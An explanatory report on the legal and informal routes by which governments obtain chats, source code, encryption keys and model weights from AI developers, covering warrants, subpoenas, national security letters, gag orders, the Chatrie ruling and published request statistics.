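# How governments obtain data, code and model weights from their own AI developers

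## What could a government want from an AI developer, and how can it get it?

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models and, in most cases, runs them for customers over the internet. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold their users' conversations, the software behind the service, the keys that protect it, and the models themselves, all of which a government might want. A government can order the company to hand these over, reach an agreement with it, or take them without its knowledge. Most of the relevant law developed around telephone, email and cloud companies, so it matters whether a government has already used a given power on an AI developer or only could use it.

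### What a developer holds

The most familiar item is user data, which American companies and lawyers divide into content and non-content data. Content is what users write and what the model answers. Non-content data is account details, payment records and logs of use. An investigator might learn from a log that an account was active at three in the morning from a hotel in Lisbon, but would need the content to see what the user asked. US law generally protects content more strictly. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, accepts a subpoena for non-content data but requires a warrant or the equivalent for content.

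The treatment of AI chats as content so far rests more on practice than on precedent. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that chats clearly are content. For over twenty years, US courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication, even though the recipient is only a computer, and typed search queries have qualified as contents. Federal agents seem to agree, since they have obtained warrants for chats held by OpenAI and by xAI, the developer of Grok. The number of requests is small for companies of this size, but it is growing. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 requests for content and 620 for non-content data in the first half of 2026, up from 75 and 224 in the previous half-year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counted 2 requests for content and 20 for non-content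 data in the second half of 2025.

AI agents can add to the data a company holds about a person. An agent is a model that acts in the user's other programs, for instance by reading mail or filling in web forms. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, reports a warning from the technologist Matt O'Shaughnessy that agents may have access to private messages, browsing history, screenshots and login credentials. An investigator who once needed separate orders to an email company and an employer might find some of the same information in one agent's history. O'Shaughnessy also noted that a company can disclose only what it keeps and can link to a particular user, so what a state can get depends largely on how the company stores data.

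A state's security service can search a company's source code, the human-readable text of its programs, for flaws that would let it break into the product later. It can also learn from the code how the company trains its models. Some of that know-how exists only in internal documents or people's heads, and the research institute RAND considers such insights harder to protect than weights because they are spread out.

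Encryption keys are secret numbers that unlock data the company stores, sends or receives. One key can give a government as much data as many separate requests for records. A company uses signing keys to mark software updates as its own. Phones and computers refuse updates without that mark, so anyone who has the signing key can send out altered software that looks genuine.

A government could also want the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model.

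Finally, a state may want to change how the model behaves rather than obtain a copy of anything. It might ask for a model that slants its answers on some subject, reports certain users, or refuses fewer requests. Developers already supply versions with reduced safeguards to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US Commerce Department's testing body, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. But Anthropic would not lift its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued, calling the label retaliation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry on *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

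### Why weights are unlike customer records

When a government seeks customer records, the company can often warn the customer, and privacy law sets conditions on disclosure to protect that person. Model weights are the company's own asset, so a developer that wants to withhold them from a state cannot cite its users' privacy and needs another ground for refusing.

A government also needs to copy a model only once, whereas an order for records yields only past data from the accounts it names, and an investigator who wants next month's messages has to go back for them. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights from theft, notes that the new holder of a copied model can reuse it, fine-tune it (train it further for a new purpose) or serve it to others at negligible marginal cost. The original may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety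 Report 2026* (2026). The new holder also doesn't have to keep the developer's safeguards. Many of these are in the weights themselves, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary could remove them and redistribute the model.

Once a government has a copy of a model's weights, nobody can recall it. During a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration over export controls, parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US signals intelligence agency, temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, as Defense One reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). That could happen because Anthropic controlled the access. It could not have cut off an agency that had the weights on its own machines. Khawam (2026) similarly writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses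 control of weights once it publishes them. But developers release better models every few months, so a state that wants to keep up has to get each new one from the developer, which leaves the developer some leverage.

### Home states and host states

A developer's home state is the country whose law governs it because its headquarters, staff or main operations are there. A host state is one where it only has customers. Some companies have two home states. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London and its parent company in California.

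When a company refuses a government's demand, its home state can search its offices, seize its servers and prosecute its executives. A host state can fine a local subsidiary or shut the service out of its market, but it often needs the home state's help to get data. OpenAI serves most of its users through a US company, and those in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish one. The US company sometimes accepts foreign legal orders directly. Otherwise, it requires the foreign agency to use a mutual legal assistance treaty or a similar channel between governments, which results in US legal process.

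Host states have some powers over AI developers, but none has a hold on an American developer comparable to the US government's. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the European Union's AI Office can require access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, under published articles of the EU's AI Act. It also describes a much blunter use of power by a home state. On June 12, 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer rather than try to sort them by nationality. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

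### Order, agreement and covert collection

Compelled access is access that a company gives because a legal order requires it, under threat of penalty. The main kinds of order are these:

- A warrant is a judge's permission to search for particular things. In the United States the judge must find probable cause, roughly a good reason to expect evidence of a crime.
- A subpoena is a demand for documents or testimony in an investigation or lawsuit. It needs much less justification than a warrant, and the recipient can ask a judge to cancel or narrow it.
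- An administrative demand comes from an agency on its own authority. Doyle (2006), in *Administrative Subpoenas in Criminal Investigations*, defines the power as one to compel testimony or documents in aid of the agency's duties. A national security letter (NSL) is an FBI demand of this sort for limited customer records. No judge issues it, and it usually carries a gag order, a legal ban on revealing that the demand arrived or what it said.
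- A directive tells a company to assist the state. The best-known kind, the Section 702 directive, takes its name from a section of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). It makes a US provider help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. A special court approves the programme's rules each year but not the individual targets.
- A notice, in British and Australian law, can reach further into the company's engineering. A technical capability notice is an order to build or keep the means of giving access. A minister issues it, and the law generally forbids the recipient to admit having one, so silence from AI developers proves nothing either way.

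Officials do not use these words consistently. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was also a "directive", and it collected nothing.

A government can get access by agreement, through sales contracts, testing programmes or quiet favours. When Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026 that the agency wanted access to "all the models", he did not specify what kind of access. Defense One listed several arrangements he might have meant, including use through a company-controlled service, a version running inside a government system, and access for security testing of classified networks. A company may also agree under pressure. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners because the US government asked it to, according to Bernama's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model After US Government Request* (2026). No order compelled OpenAI to do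 this, but it came two weeks after Lutnick's letter, which RUSI reads as a reminder that a state can also command what a company now offers voluntarily.

Covert collection is collection by a state without the company's knowledge. An agency might tap a cable, break into a server or recruit an engineer. Under a gag order, by contrast, the company knows about the collection but has to keep quiet. Covert collection can be legal, since a court or a minister might have approved it in secret.

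Government powers over AI developers differ in what they cover, who approves their use, whether they can make a company build something, who may know about them, and how anyone can challenge them. A power can be broad in one respect and limited in another. For example, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, covers models but not user data. Developers can give the federal government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. It does not require companies to build anything.

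The NSA's director decides which models the scheme covers, with the help of a classified test of their hacking ability. The government shares the results with developers "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that developers can neither see nor contest the test, but he accepted that they can decline to give access (Breaking Defense, 2026). As of mid-October 2026, the administration had still not published its framework (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*).

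### One foreign user, then the model

Suppose a US intelligence agency wants the chats of a man in Jakarta who uses an American chatbot. In a criminal case, investigators could serve the developer with a warrant. For intelligence purposes, the agency would more likely use a Section 702 directive, which needs no warrant for him because he is a foreigner abroad. The directive can bind only an "electronic communication service provider", a legal class of company, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government has ever treated an AI developer as one. US law lets companies report national security demands only in broad ranges and after a delay. Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 for all of 2024, a range that combines national security letters, orders and directives, so it may have received none.

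Asking the developer to volunteer the chats would probably fail. OpenAI, for example, discloses user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. The agency has more options if it acts covertly, and several of them bypass the developer. It could, for instance, break into the man's phone and read the chats there.

If the agency also wants the model, it is unclear whether a legal order would work, because warrants and Section 702 directives exist to obtain evidence and communications, and no court or agency is publicly known to have ordered a developer to surrender its weights. The closest known example is a threat from early 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the national interest, to force Anthropic to give the Pentagon full access to its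 models, according to TechRadar's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request*.

Getting model weights by agreement is far easier, and the US government has already done it. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which does nuclear weapons research, announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on its supercomputer Venado, which is on a classified network. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes a press account of the delivery, in which an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and the weights in locked metal briefcases.

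To take the model covertly, the agency would have to copy the same files out of a data centre unnoticed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of model weights being stolen as of December 2025, but cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. The absence of known cases is fairly weak evidence that no theft has happened, since copying a file leaves the original in place.

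### Why governments want access, and why critics object

Governments want chats as evidence of crime, as they do emails and search histories. One warrant served on OpenAI concerned child safety, and Abdalla describes it as properly limited and useful in solving a disturbing case. Spies want chats too, because their foreign targets use American chatbots. The newest motive is fear of what the models can do. Some can now find and exploit unknown software flaws, and officials want to test such models before the public or an enemy has them. The Decoder reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The need for such tests is a good reason to let government testers use a model, but a weaker reason to give them the weights, which many tests do not require.

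Critics worry first about security. A key held by the government, or a second copy of the weights in a government data centre, is one more thing for a foreign intelligence service to steal. If a company builds a way for its home government to get into its systems, an intruder who finds it can use it too.

Civil-liberties groups also expect abuse. EFF, the American digital-rights group, argues that if a company stores a lot of data about its users, police and private litigants will eventually seek it. It points to "keyword" warrants, which ask a search company to identify everyone who typed a certain phrase. An agency could make the same demand of a chatbot company. In a court brief, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups add that US agencies already collect Americans' data in bulk, partly by buying it (summarised in MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security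 risk label*, 2026). If they are right, a strict rule for warrants would offer only limited protection.

The objection about concentrated power applies most strongly to model weights. Anthropic can partly enforce its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons while it runs the model, because it can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. If an agency runs its own copy on a classified network, those limits depend on a contract, and the developer may be unable to check whether the agency complies.

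## What can police, prosecutors and regulators obtain with ordinary legal process?

Most of the government demands that AI developers publicly report are requests for information about particular users, usually in a criminal investigation. In the United States, the main law on such requests is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It bars the companies it covers from voluntarily giving the government their users' communications, with some exceptions, such as emergencies. It also sets the kind of legal order the government needs to compel a company to hand them over.

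### What each kind of data requires

Investigators need a stronger justification for more revealing data, as Pfefferkorn (2026) explains in *Intro to the U.S. Legal System, Privacy, Surveillance & Law Enforcement*:

- A subpoena is enough for basic subscriber information, such as a name, an address, and the times and internet addresses of logins. Prosecutors can usually issue one without asking a judge.
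- Other records about an account, such as a detailed log of activity, generally require a court order. The judge must see specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation, which is a lower bar than probable cause.
- Content requires a warrant, and therefore probable cause.

These rules concern stored data. Investigators would need a wiretap order to read chats as a suspect types them. Such an order is harder to get than a warrant, and none against an AI developer is publicly known. If an agency fears that a user will delete old chats, it can tell the company, without a judge's approval, to preserve them for 90 days while it seeks a warrant. Anthropic received seven preservation requests in the second half of 2025, covering 29 accounts.

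The warrant rule for content is weaker in the Act's text than in practice. The text lets the government use a subpoena for some content that is more than 180 days old, a provision that McCutcheon considers unconstitutional. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) adds that under some interpretations the government also needs no warrant for content the user has already opened. That exception would cover most AI chats, since people read a chatbot's answer as it arrives.

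In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Constitution requires a warrant for email even where the Act does not, and large technology companies have insisted on warrants for content ever since. OpenAI also requires a warrant for content. xAI's policy is vaguer. According to Pfefferkorn, the company asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". The Washington Stand reported that a bill before Congress would abolish the 180-day rule.

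### Does the Act cover AI chats?

The Act protects ChatGPT users only if their chats count as "contents" and OpenAI is the kind of company the Act covers. Otherwise, police could try to subpoena the chats as they would a shop's sales records, and users would have to rely on the Constitution for protection.

Pell, a former federal prosecutor, and Salgado, who ran Google's law enforcement response for 13 years, argue that chats with an AI model count as electronic communications. Congress defined "electronic communication" broadly, and the definition does not require a second person, so it covers someone who uploads a file for their own use. Congress also knew that people would send data to a distant computer for processing, and Pell and Salgado see a prompt as an example. Pfefferkorn reaches the same conclusion from court rulings on web browsing and search queries, and extends it to the model's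 answers because they also convey the substance of the exchange.

The Act covers two classes of company. An "electronic communication service" lets users send and receive messages, and a "remote computing service" stores or processes data for the public. A chatbot company seems to fit at least the second description. The Act's provision on remote computing covers material "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent, which fits a chatbot's answers fairly well. But the provision applies only if the company is not allowed to use the content for anything besides storage and processing. A developer that trains new models on its users' chats might fail that condition, and would then have to argue that it is a communication service instead.

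No appeals court is known to have settled any of this. The best official evidence is a Homeland Security agent's affidavit for a warrant to get ChatGPT data, which cites the Act's sections on both classes of company without choosing between them. Pfefferkorn treats this as a concession that the Act applies, but she admits that the agent, who worked from a field office in Maine, may simply have copied a template for email warrants. The FBI's warrant to xAI is sealed, so outsiders cannot check which law it relied on. A precedent may be slow to come, because an agency that offers a warrant has no dispute with a company that asks for one. The question will probably reach a court only when an agency tries to get chats with less than a warrant.

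### The warrants to OpenAI and xAI

The Homeland Security warrant became public in October 2025, after Forbes found it in court records unsealed in Maine. Agents were looking for the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material. He had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and had shared some of his prompts and the answers. The chats had no apparent connection to the crime, but they were distinctive enough to identify an account. One was about *Star Trek* and another produced a poem in "Trump-style", according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*. The government asked OpenAI for the name, address, payment data and other conversations of the person who had entered two specific prompts and received those specific answers, and OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet.

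The agent reproduced ChatGPT's lengthy answers over five pages of the affidavit, and Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, thinks a false match was highly unlikely. The government has arrested a suspect, but it is hard to say how much OpenAI's data contributed because the contents of the spreadsheet are not public.

In the xAI case, the FBI already had a suspect. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* reports that he was accused of a long campaign of harassment against the husband of a woman he knew, and of using Grok to make more than 200 sexual videos of her without her consent. Agents searched his home, and he told them he used AI. They then found searches for Grok in the browser history of a seized Chromebook and obtained his prompts from xAI with a warrant.

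This was much like a warrant for a known person's email. OpenAI, by contrast, had to find an account from a piece of text. Its reply suggests it can search its stored conversations this way, but it has not said how far back it can search or whether it treats paid accounts differently.

### Reverse searches after *Chatrie*

In a reverse search, investigators start with a clue and ask a company which users match it. Police use a geofence warrant to learn whose phones were near a crime scene, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* explains. Keyword warrants are also reverse searches, as was the OpenAI warrant, though it was very narrow. A broader warrant might cover every account that had entered "how to get abortion pills", one of EFF's examples of a sensitive prompt.

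Such requests can multiply quickly once a company starts to comply. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. These figures come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which concerned a bank robbery in Virginia. Police had a warrant for data on every phone within 150 metres of the bank during one hour. Google gave them anonymised locations for 19 users. The police chose nine to examine more closely, then asked for the names of three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie.

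On June 29, 2026, the court ruled 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches and generally requires a warrant. The government had relied partly on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose their constitutional privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business. The court created the doctrine in the 1970s for bank records and dialled telephone numbers, but in this case refused to apply it to phone location data, even for a period as short as two hours.

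The Court's reasoning fits AI chats better than its formal ruling does. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, compared location histories to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even though a company stores them, and wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Both points apply to chatbot conversations too. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but relied on property law. He noted that Google let Chatrie edit, export and delete his location history, and chatbot companies commonly offer some of the same controls.

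But the ruling covers only location data. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought that Google search histories still fell "squarely within the third-party doctrine". He complained that the majority had given no clear way to tell which data the doctrine still covers, and predicted that its warrant requirement might spread to all digital surveillance. Defence lawyers hope it does spread. NACDL, the criminal defence lawyers' association whose legal centre litigated the case, has published an advisory on how lawyers can use the ruling in cases involving other technologies.

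For a company that already demands a warrant before it discloses chats, the more important question is whether a reverse warrant is valid at all. The court left that to a lower court, which must decide whether each stage of the search had probable cause and a precise enough description. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have ruled against the second and third stages because the police, not a judge, chose whom to examine further. They had first asked for more data on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. If police sent OpenAI a common phrase and then picked names from the results, their warrant would have the same weakness. Searching for the two long exchanges in the Homeland Security case would not raise that problem. Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* expected courts to accept narrow requests for chats more readily than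 warrants for common search terms.

A court can accept this argument and still admit the evidence. The trial judge in *Chatrie* found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith. A company's willingness to object before it hands over data therefore matters a good deal. OpenAI's policy requires a request to "unambiguously identify" the accounts it concerns, which a prompt typed by thousands of people would not do. But the policy does not bind judges, so OpenAI would have to ask a court to cancel or narrow a warrant based on such a prompt. Google instead moved location histories onto users' own devices in 2025 so that it could no longer comply with warrants for them.

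### How often governments ask

The number of requests to OpenAI, including emergency requests, rose about elevenfold, from 71 in the second half of 2024 to 794 in the first half of 2026.

| Company and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
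| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

As of July 23, 2026, Anthropic's Transparency Hub listed no report on government requests for 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't hand over data in response to every request. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed some data in response to 146 of the 224 non-content requests, 62 of the 75 content requests and one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic provided data for its two content requests and 7 of its 20 other requests. The published totals don't include reasons for nondisclosure, which could be legal objections or a lack of matching records.

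The number of requests is also an imperfect measure of how many people are affected. Anthropic's two content requests concerned eight accounts. The table leaves out national security demands and chats that police find on a seized phone or laptop. Anthropic encourages agencies to seek data directly from its customers where possible. If a law firm uses Claude, an investigator may serve the demand on the firm instead, and it would not appear in Anthropic's figures.

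### Data stored abroad

A developer cannot avoid an American warrant just by keeping its servers in another country. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails stored in Ireland. The law requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is. It amends the Stored Communications Act, so it binds AI developers only if that Act covers them, and no court is publicly known to have applied it to one.

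OpenAI tells agencies outside Ireland to request data on its Irish company's European users through diplomatic or similar channels, so the FBI would normally go through the Irish authorities to get a Parisian's chats. But if OpenAI's American company can retrieve those chats itself, a US court might find that it controls them and order it to produce them. The company could then face a US order to disclose the chats and a European privacy law that restricts disclosure.

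The CLOUD Act also lets a foreign government that has an agreement with the United States under the Act send its own orders for content directly to American companies, instead of going through the usual treaty request and an American judge. As of April 2026, only Britain and Australia had such agreements, according to Pfefferkorn.

### Regulators and internal documents

The Stored Communications Act protects users' communications but does little to protect a developer's own files. A regulator that suspects a company of misleading its customers can demand internal emails, test results and safety reports without a search warrant. The company can object that a demand is too broad or irrelevant, but it usually can't refuse just because the documents are confidential.

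US regulators have already used this power on AI developers. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month. The FTC issues such demands itself but must go to court to enforce them if a company refuses.

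States can do much the same. In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general sent OpenAI a broad subpoena about its advertising, data handling and effects on minors and older people, according to PR Times' *Multiple U.S. State Attorneys General Launch Investigation into OpenAI* (2026). Such an investigation can reveal far more about how a company works than a warrant for one user's chats. It could in principle extend to source code or training records if they were relevant, but neither the FTC nor any state is publicly known to have demanded model weights.

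## What is a national security letter, and what may a company say about receiving one?

In a criminal case, police can subpoena the name behind a ChatGPT account. In a terrorism or espionage case, the FBI can instead demand it with a national security letter (NSL), which doesn't need a judge's approval and usually comes with a gag order. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures that include these letters, but only as ranges too wide to show whether either company has ever received one.

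### What the FBI can ask for

Five federal statutes allow such letters, and most of them concern banks and credit agencies. The one that could apply to an AI developer is section 2709 of title 18, the U.S. Code's *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*. It works like this:

1. The FBI must have an authorised investigation to protect against international terrorism or "clandestine intelligence activities". It cannot investigate an American solely for activity that the First Amendment protects, such as giving a speech.
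2. The letter must be based on a specific person, organisation, telephone number or account.
3. A senior official certifies in writing that the records are relevant to the investigation. This can be the FBI's director, a headquarters official ranked at least Deputy Assistant Director, or the Special Agent in Charge of a field office.
4. The company must comply. If it refuses, the Attorney General can ask a court to order it to, and disobeying the court is contempt.

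Relevance is a low standard. The FBI only has to show that the details would help an investigation, not that the account holder is a spy or even a suspect. The second step sets a real limit, because it seems to rule out a letter asking OpenAI to name everyone who typed a certain phrase. The FBI would need to start from an email address or an account. A company can ask a judge to narrow or cancel a letter that is "unreasonable, oppressive, or otherwise unlawful", under the U.S. Code's *Judicial review of requests for information*.

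The subsection on what the FBI may request lists a customer's name, address, length of service, and local and long-distance toll billing records. But the statute is badly drafted, and its opening subsection also requires companies to hand over "electronic communication transactional records", which that list omits. In 2008 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the shorter list was exhaustive, but that it could cover some electronic records that resemble a telephone bill. The FBI might argue that a log of when someone used a chatbot is such a record, and a developer could reply that using a chatbot is not like calling another person.

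On any reading, the list excludes prompts and answers, because they are content. It also excludes model weights, which are not even records about a customer. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe NSLs as requests for limited information about a user's identity.

The statute covers only a "wire or electronic communication service provider". No court has publicly decided whether a chatbot company counts as one for NSLs, a question that also arises under the Stored Communications Act. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly confirmed receiving an NSL.

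### How many letters the FBI sends

The FBI issued 8,865 national security letters in 2025, containing 29,203 requests for information, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). A letter that asks about three email addresses counts as three requests. The FBI had issued more than 10,800 letters in each of the two previous years.

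The Justice Department (2026) breaks down the same 29,203 requests by the people they concerned. The FBI sought more than basic subscriber details on 1,962 Americans and 3,819 foreigners, and only subscriber details on another 1,690 people. The FBI may count someone twice if it spells their name two ways or uses two of the statutes, so the real number of people is probably somewhat lower. These totals include letters to banks and credit agencies, and the government does not say how many letters went to technology companies or to AI developers in particular.

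### The gag and how a company can contest it

A gag does not come with every letter automatically. An official of the same rank as the one who signs the letter must certify that disclosure "may result in" one of four harms:

- danger to national security
- interference with a criminal, counterterrorism or counterintelligence investigation
- interference with diplomatic relations
- danger to someone's life or safety

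The company then may not tell anyone that the FBI asked for the records, except the employees it needs in order to comply, a lawyer, and anyone else the FBI approves. The gag applies to them too. The FBI can demand the names of everyone the company tells except the lawyer.

A company that wants a judge to review the gag can file a petition or notify the government, which then has 30 days to ask a court for a nondisclosure order. The company must stay silent in the meantime. The judge must issue the order if there is "reason to believe" that disclosure may cause one of the four harms. If the government asks, the judge must examine its evidence in private, so the company may have to argue against reasons it cannot read.

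Gags used to last indefinitely. Under procedures it adopted in 2015, the FBI reviews each gag when the investigation closes and three years after a full investigation begins, but a gag can remain in force after both reviews.

### Twenty years of lawsuits

Most of these safeguards exist because a few recipients sued. In 2004 the FBI served a letter on Nicholas Merrill, who ran Calyx, a small internet company in New York. The gag had no time limit, and the statute did not mention a right to consult a lawyer. Merrill sued as "John Doe", with help from the American Civil Liberties Union, and a federal judge struck the statute down that year. In 2006 Congress gave recipients access to lawyers and courts, but the same judge found the new gag rules unconstitutional as well.

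On appeal, Judge Newman (2008), in *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey*, suggested a procedure called reciprocal notice rather than requiring the FBI, which sent tens of thousands of letters a year, to seek a judge's approval for each gag. Under this procedure, which Georgetown Law's *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey* (2008) summarises, the FBI would tell recipients that they could object, perhaps within ten days, and would then have perhaps 30 days to go to court itself. The government would also bear the burden of proof, and judges would no longer have to treat an official's certification as conclusive. The government let its deadline for going to the Supreme Court pass, according to a press release from the NYCLU, the New York branch of the American Civil Liberties Union.

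The district court held a closed hearing under the new procedure and kept Merrill's gag in place, though it gave him an unclassified summary of the government's reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* (2009). He could not reveal his name until 2010. In 2015 a judge lifted the rest of the gag, and Merrill published the list of what the FBI had asked for in 2004. The list went well beyond a name and a telephone bill, and included a customer's web browsing history, records of online purchases and the internet addresses of people the customer had been in touch with. For over a decade, the public could not see how broadly the FBI had interpreted its powers.

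A second set of cases began in California in 2011. In 2013 Judge Susan Illston ruled the whole statute unconstitutional and ordered the FBI to stop issuing letters under it, but she suspended her order while the government appealed. A presidential review group then recommended that a judge approve every letter in advance (Congressional Research Service, 2014). Congress did not require this, but in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 it wrote reciprocal notice into law, banned the use of the letters for bulk collection and let companies publish rough counts of the demands they received. A later edition of the Congressional Research Service's report describes these changes.

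The companies, later identified as the telephone company CREDO Mobile and Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, kept fighting the amended law. EFF, which represented both, could not name Cloudflare until days before a hearing in March 2017. That July the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the gag. Judge Ikuta, in *In re National Security Letter*, agreed with the companies that the gag restricts speech because of its content. It therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires a restriction to serve a compelling interest and be no broader than necessary. The court found that it passed. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the main reasons were that officials can allow partial disclosure, courts can adjust a gag, and gags do not last indefinitely. The court reissued the opinion in 2022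 with minor changes.

The last big case arose in 2014, when Twitter wanted to publish exactly how many national security demands it had received, including any zeros, and the FBI told it that the figures were classified. In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), the Ninth Circuit read the government's secret evidence and ruled against Twitter, partly because the company could still publish the number as a range. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024.

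Both decisions bind federal courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, so either company would probably lose a general constitutional challenge to the statute there. It could still argue that the FBI had no good reason for a particular gag, which is how CREDO won the right to identify itself in 2016.

### Why secrecy, and why not

The government's main reason for secrecy is that a suspect who learns of an investigation can flee, delete evidence or warn others. It also argues that even the total number of demands a company receives is useful to an enemy. If a spy agency knew that one email service had received hundreds of demands and another had received none, it could tell its agents which to use.

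The first argument is strong while an investigation is active, but much weaker ten years later, as in Merrill's case. The strength of the second depends on the company's size. A foreign spy learns little from an exact count at a service with hundreds of millions of users, because he can't tell whether he is one of the few people the FBI asked about. At a small or new service, the difference between zero and one could be a real clue. That is a reason to delay or round small companies' figures, but a weaker reason to hide exact totals for a service as large as ChatGPT.

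Opponents reply that a gag is a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which American courts normally treat with great suspicion. AAUP's *John Doe, Inc. v. Mukasey* recounts that the district court in Merrill's case found the ban on disclosure too broad for its purpose. The gag also prevents the people best able to tell the public how the FBI uses the power from doing so.

In 2014, Cloudflare lawyer Kenneth Carter met a congressional staff member to express concern about NSLs. The staff member told him that the FBI could not send one to a company like Cloudflare, and read him the statute to prove it. Carter knew that Cloudflare had received one the year before, but the gag barred him from correcting her. Similarly, a lawyer at an AI developer might now know whether the FBI treats chatbots as a communication service, but be unable to tell the members of Congress who are writing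 AI laws.

### Gags on ordinary subpoenas and warrants

Ordinary subpoenas and warrants can also come with a gag order, but the rules for imposing one are stricter. Under the Stored Communications Act, a judge must issue the order and must find reason to believe that disclosure *will* cause harm, such as flight or the destruction of evidence. For an NSL, the FBI imposes the gag itself, on the ground that disclosure *may* cause harm.

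In December 2023, prosecutors in Washington tried to save time by getting a blanket gag order from a magistrate judge. It let them forbid any company they subpoenaed in one investigation over the following year from disclosing the subpoena, provided they decided each time that disclosure would be harmful. The next month they used it on a subpoena to X, formerly Twitter, for the records of two users.

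In July 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for X. Judge Garcia (2025) wrote in *In re: Sealed Case* that the Act requires the court to assess the risk, and that the magistrate had in effect left that assessment to the government. The magistrate could not have known whose records prosecutors would seek months later, or whether the investigation would still be secret by then. Reason (2025) attributed the government's loss to the order's breadth.

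The ruling is useful to companies but narrow. The judges did not decide whether such gags violate the First Amendment. They said that one order can properly cover several existing subpoenas, and left open the possibility that a more limited order could cover future ones. In principle, the reasoning protects an AI developer as much as X, if the Act covers AI developers at all. If it does not, prosecutors would need some other authority to gag them.

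A company that contests a gag order still has to hand over the data on time. In early 2023, Twitter received a warrant for Donald Trump's account along with a gag order, and wanted the court to rule on the gag order before it handed over the data. It missed the deadline by three days and had to pay $350,000 for contempt. Judge Pan (2023) upheld both the gag order and the penalty. EFF argued in a brief that the decision undermined more than a century of First Amendment law.

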